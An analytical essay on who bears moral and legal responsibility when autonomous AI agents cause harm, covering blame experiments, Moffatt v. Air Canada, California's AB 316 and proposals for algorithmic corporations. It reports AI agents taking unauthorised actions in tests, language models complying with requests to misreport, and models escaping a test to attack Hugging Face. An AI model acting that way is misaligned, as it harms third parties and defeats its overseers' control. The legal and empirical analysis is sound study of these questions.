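Some philosophers deny that the responsibility gap exists. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that autonomous AI does not cause one. Others, according to *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), think that moral institutions are flexible enough to cope with new machines. Another argument is that AI makes too many people responsible, since everyone who designed, sold, configured or used a harmful system may be partly responsible.

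Matthias's argument is weakest where he infers a lack of responsibility from unpredictable behaviour. Developers can often predict roughly how many failures will occur without knowing which ones, as an insurer can with house fires. Britain's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in about 21 percent of its runs with Mythos 5. Anyone who repeated that exercise with the same safeguards could expect a similar result, so they would be knowingly taking a risk even though they would not know which run would go wrong or how.

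That reply works less well the first time a new kind of harm appears, because nobody yet knows how often it occurs. Identifying many responsible people also doesn't settle whom a victim should sue. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that users, developers, deployers and third parties each lack complete control over an agent, which makes it hard to blame any one of them.

Trystan Goetze takes a middle position in a FAccT paper also called *Mind the Gap*, arguing that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even though they are not to blame for the harm (Goetze 2022). The idea comes from *Moral entanglement* (Goetze 2021), which distinguishes three ways of taking responsibility for what someone or something else did: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window can offer to pay for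 it, and then do so, without having done anything wrong. This explains why an engineer might owe something to the victim of an unforeseeable accident. But such a moral duty is of limited use to a victim whom the engineer ignores, which is one reason to look at the law as well.

### How blame changes when the AI chooses the means

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants. Each participant read a short story in which a user and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the loss and how much each was to blame, so they could blame both heavily or neither.

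In the second study, Carro and Lagnado varied who had decided what:

| Who chose the goal and the means | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose both and told the AI to hack the accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asked for money; AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both, in order to gain influence | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The researchers recruited 159 people (the reported group sizes add up to 162, so the paper contains a small error). Participants blamed the user more than the AI by 0.96 standard deviations in the first row, and the AI more than the user by 0.48 and 0.44 standard deviations in the other two.

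The 37-point fall in the user's blame once the AI chooses the means is weaker support for the critics than it appears, because the user in the first row ordered a crime and the user in the second made an innocent request. People would blame the second user less even if a human assistant had done the hacking. Comparing the second and third rows is a better test of autonomy, because in neither does the user ask for anything illegal. The AI has considerably more freedom in the third row, but the ratings hardly change. Participants still gave 49 points of blame to a user who had chosen neither the goal nor the means.

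The third study swapped the roles. When an AI asked a human to make money and the human chose to hack, participants gave the human about 94 points of blame and the AI about 25. An AI that made the same choice had received 74. Participants also blamed a human who had only asked for money (50) more than an AI that had done so (about 25). People seem to expect more of humans in either role. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* likewise reports that people hold AI systems responsible, but less so than humans.

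The fourth study is the most relevant to companies because it added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause in both versions. Adding the developer hardly changed their ratings of the AI, but it lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the AI had chosen the means. So the blame taken off the user did not all go to the AI, at least when participants knew that a company had been careless.

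In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, blame for the user was 28, down from 50 in the earlier study, although the user had done the same thing in both. The two studies recruited different people, so some of the difference could come from the sample. If the result holds up, a detailed diagram of an agent's components could make the person who gave the instruction look less responsible, which is an example of the problem of many hands.

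Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people blame the machine or the human more. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, one in health care that found little difference, and one in farming in which people blamed a robot less than they blamed a human or a company for the same decision. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* tested 1,802 people across four countries. Participants gave users more credit for good text if the AI had learned from the users' own writing, but this did not change how much they blamed users for harmful text, with a partial exception in China.

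### How blame changes with the description

None of the first four studies by Carro and Lagnado tests the critics' main claim, because the studies varied what the AI did in the story, whereas the critics are worried about describing the same events in different words. Carro and Lagnado mention an earlier study by Joo, which found that people who see more of a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable. That is close to what the critics predict, but people can see a mind in a machine for many reasons besides the words in a report.

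Epstein and colleagues came closer to testing this directly, starting from a real dispute over credit. In 2018, Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait printed from the output of a machine-learning program, for $432,500. Obvious, the French collective that selected and printed the image, told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art". Robbie Barrat, a programmer whose published code Obvious appears to have reused with small changes, received nothing.

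In their main experiment, some participants read about an AI tool that an artist used, and others read about an AI artist with human-like qualities. They then divided responsibility among the AI and the people involved, including the artist and the "technologist" who had created the learning algorithm. The test statistics imply about 320 participants. Assuming two equal groups, the differences work out roughly as follows:

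| Who | Change when the AI was an "agent", in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The AI | +0.29 |
| The technologist | +0.35 |
| The artist | −0.38 |

These effects are modest but large enough to matter in a dispute over money. Participants also changed how they would divide an award or a fine, giving the artist a smaller share and the technologist a larger one. The pattern was similar whether the picture sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law.

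The critics are therefore partly right. Human-like language reduced the responsibility assigned to the person who used the system but increased it for the person who built it. Epstein and colleagues had thought it might reduce responsibility for everyone involved. Applied to a company that uses another firm's agent, the result would suggest that saying "the agent decided" shifts blame from the company to the developer. The experiment gives no clear prediction for a developer that runs its own agent, because it is both builder and user.

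Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their two descriptions differed in behaviour as well as vocabulary. The AI artist acted more independently than the tool, so either difference could have produced the effect. Their participants also judged art rather than, for example, deleted records.

### Cheating by setting a goal

People who expect to escape blame may also behave worse in the first place. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and reporting all sixes paid 60.

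The first study randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways:

| Method | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Enter each number | 95% |
| Rules | State what to report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| Examples | Choose one of three sets of past reports to train the program | about 50% |
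| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who did.

The table is close to a scale of what Chan and colleagues call underspecification. To cheat by setting rules, a participant must write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". Someone who turns a dial towards profit gets the same money without stating the lie. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating morally easier because it lets people keep some doubt about what they have asked for.

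Vagueness may not explain the whole effect. Honesty fell by about 20 points even with explicit rules, so delegating itself seems to matter. The figure of 15 percent also looks worse than it might because only one of the seven positions on the dial counted as honest, though the main result held when the researchers compared the size of the false reports.

The effect was milder when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as most people do with today's agents. When 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, about 25 percent of the instructions asked for some cheating by the writers' own account, much as with rules. Participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. In a second game, about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they told machines to declare 82.9 percent on average and humans 85.0 percent. Participants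 could have been as vague in writing as with a dial, but most were not.

The agents' behaviour differed much more than their instructions did. Humans complied with about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, even though complying paid better. In the dice game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. Across both games, the models' rate was between about 60 and 95 percent. Newer models may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's own message reduced compliance most, while general reminders about fairness had little effect on three of the four models.

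A dishonest manager who delegates to a person risks a refusal and creates a witness. Delegating to software greatly reduces the risk of refusal, although Köbis and colleagues note that it may leave more evidence. Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved better when they delegated in a game in which players must cooperate to avoid a shared loss.

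The dial results are the most worrying for the law. If people were responsible only for what they explicitly ordered, someone who wanted to cheat could avoid responsibility by giving an agent an open-ended goal and not asking how the agent met it.

### A chatbot's promise

The best-known case about blaming software is a dispute with Air Canada over a refund of a few hundred dollars. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied within a week, and did not get the refund.

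In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Air Canada did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, concluded that this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. He found that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

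The case has less legal authority than its fame suggests. As Business Law Today points out, a tribunal decided it, not a court. An employee represented the airline and gave no reasons for its main argument. The chatbot also had almost no agency because it could only supply text, so comparing it to a web page worked well. The comparison would be less natural for an agent that had negotiated a fare with a customer and charged a credit card.

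### California's ban on the excuse

A California statute covers defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), they may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) dates the law to 13 October 2025, and Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as its effective date.

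The law does not need a threshold of agency, because its definition covers AI systems at any level of autonomy. It also does not make anybody automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to establish a claim, for instance under the existing rule that people must pay for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. The defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or produce evidence that somebody else was at fault. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

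The right to argue that a harm was unforeseeable matters most. Matthias's responsibility gap arises because nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, and a company in California can still argue much the same thing if it avoids the word "autonomously". Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the permitted argument from the forbidden one.

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is a useful test. Stan (2026) wrote in August, in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, that it was legally unclear who was liable. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, OpenAI could not use the models' autonomy as a defense, because it had both developed and used them. It could argue that they escaped through a software flaw that even the software's maker did not know about, and that the maker shared the fault. Hugging Face could reply that a company testing its models' hacking skills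 with the usual filters switched off should expect them to look for such flaws.

The next company to have such an accident would be in a weaker position. Three organisations have now published detailed accounts of models attacking real targets during tests, and a plaintiff could use them to show that the danger was foreseeable. A company that advertises its product as an agent that finds its own way to a goal would also have trouble claiming to be surprised when the product does so. In this respect, openly recognising agency should make liability stricter.

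### What agency law can and cannot do

Chan and colleagues argued that calling a system an agent excuses nobody, because agents have principals, the people on whose behalf they act. Under the law of agency, which governs such relationships between people, a principal is bound by some of an agent's actions but not others. Suppose a shopper tells an AI agent to buy a printer, and it also signs up for two years of ink deliveries. The shopper is bound if the instructions covered the subscription, expressly or by implication (actual authority). The shopper may also be bound if their own conduct gave the seller good reason to think the agent was authorized (apparent authority). Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's note, says these questions are unsettled for AI agents. It also questions whether a shopper has agreed to terms that only the agent has read.

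Liability is harder to assign for injuries than for contracts. An employer usually pays for an injury if an employee caused it by breaking a legal duty at work. An AI agent has no legal duties to break, and courts cannot look for its intentions in the usual way. They would have to judge its behaviour by the standard of a careful person, or look for a mistake by whoever uses the agent. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* uses agency law mainly to identify problems, such as agents that have wide discretion or know things their principals do not. The traditional remedies work less well for AI agents, because a principal cannot penalise a program by cutting its pay and usually cannot watch it closely enough to catch its mistakes.

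These difficulties may not require a new body of law. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely fits existing tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch sees distinctive problems only with complex systems and those that benefit third parties, and recommends targeted refinements. The printer example fits that view fairly well, since the user, the seller and the agent's maker are all easy to find.

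### Companies run by software

Finding the responsible person is harder when agents recruit other agents. Srinivasan (2026) argues that AB 316 assumes a simple chain from developer to deployer to user, and wants lawmakers to require systems that make each agent's actions traceable. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 whose assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

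Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification links each of an AI agent's actions to a human, so that the law can hold the human to account. "Thick" identification separates one AI agent from another, so that the law can penalise the agent itself. They think thick identification is necessary because people cannot fully control agents that work for long periods, and they say it does not depend on whether the agents are conscious.

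They propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", to do both jobs. An A-corp would own property, make contracts and face lawsuits like any company, but AI systems would run it:

1. Identifiable humans own the A-corp and give a digital certificate to an AI manager.
2. The manager can pass limited permissions to other agents.
3. The law recognises an action as the A-corp's only if it carries the certificate, which leads back to the owners.
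4. If the A-corp causes harm, it pays damages and has less money for computing power.
5. Agents that need computing power to reach their goals therefore have a reason to avoid causing harm.

The first three steps would help victims even if one rejects the rest, and they resemble the agent identifiers that Chan and others proposed in 2024. They would do little about an agent that acted without its certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

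The last two steps assume that an agent tries to keep its resources for later. That may become true, but Anthropic found no sign in its own incidents of any goal beyond the assigned task. A fine next year would do little to deter a model whose only goal is to finish its current exercise, so its owners would have to respond to the fine, as they do now.

The A-corp could also widen the gap it is meant to close. Arbel and colleagues say owners could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted. If an A-corp with $10,000 caused $1 million of damage that its owners could not have averted, the victims might recover one percent. Critics of the European Parliament's "electronic persons" raised a similar objection in 2017. Compulsory insurance or minimum capital would reduce the problem if regulators could estimate the likely damage.

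### Where victims may still find nobody to sue

A group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center would use older categories. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain sort AI systems by analogy with medieval English animal law:

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: New York City's business-advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have modified |
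| High risk | Pit bull: software that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

New York's chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a share of workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that answer, but under this scheme the city would have to correct it and compensate anyone the answer harmed. Owners of pit bulls would face closer regulation as well as liability.

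The attack on Hugging Face fits the pit bull scenario better than the wolf scenario, which is how Farrar presents it. OpenAI owned the models, ran the test and published an account of what happened. The wolf scenario would better fit the cases in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), where an agent keeps running after its owner has died, or an owner hides behind anonymous shell companies. Changing the vocabulary would not give the victims of such an agent anyone to sue. They would need registration, traceable payments or a compensation fund.

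The more immediate problem is that companies everyone can identify may still avoid liability. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, Just Security, 2 December 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. A developer is often one step removed from the harm and can argue that a customer chose the tools and permissions. AB 316 expressly allows evidence of that kind.

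AIhub reported in August 2026 that the EU had withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive and that a proposed amendment had pushed meaningful enforcement of the AI Act back to 2027 or 2028. However, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. The injured person would still have to show that an agent was defective, which is harder when it completed its assigned task in a harmful way.

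### Whether liability has become weaker or sharper

In law, recognising agency has not yet weakened human liability in any of these examples, and in California it has made that liability somewhat clearer. AB 316 acknowledges that AI systems can have autonomy but bars defendants from using it as an excuse, which is very close to what Chan and colleagues had in mind. *Moffatt* reached a similar result by treating the software as part of a website. Human liability is weakest where it depends on foreseeability, and describing agents' abilities more frankly should help plaintiffs on that point.

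Public opinion is less reassuring for people who want users to take more care. Readers blame a user much less for an innocent request that goes wrong than for an order to commit a crime. Human-like descriptions of a system also seem to move some responsibility from the user to the developer, so blame shifts mostly from one human to another.

A better experiment would describe one incident in four ways, pairing each of two wordings, "the agent decided" and "the software ran", with a high and a low level of actual autonomy. It would name the company that deployed the system and the one that built it, give participants the instructions a jury receives, and ask them to set damages as well as assign blame. The experiment would need around 130 people for each wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of wording as large as the one in the art experiment, about 0.35 standard deviations.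 Detecting a smaller effect would take many more people, but such an effect might also matter less to a jury that has heard days of evidence.

Court records will eventually provide a stronger test. Researchers could compare lawsuits in California with those in states that still allow the autonomy defence, and count how often defendants avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the system did. If such arguments succeed more often for agents than for ordinary software with similar faults, the responsibility gap Matthias described will have appeared in practice. Settlements will leave the evidence incomplete, as they did with RealPage, because they seldom establish who was at fault.
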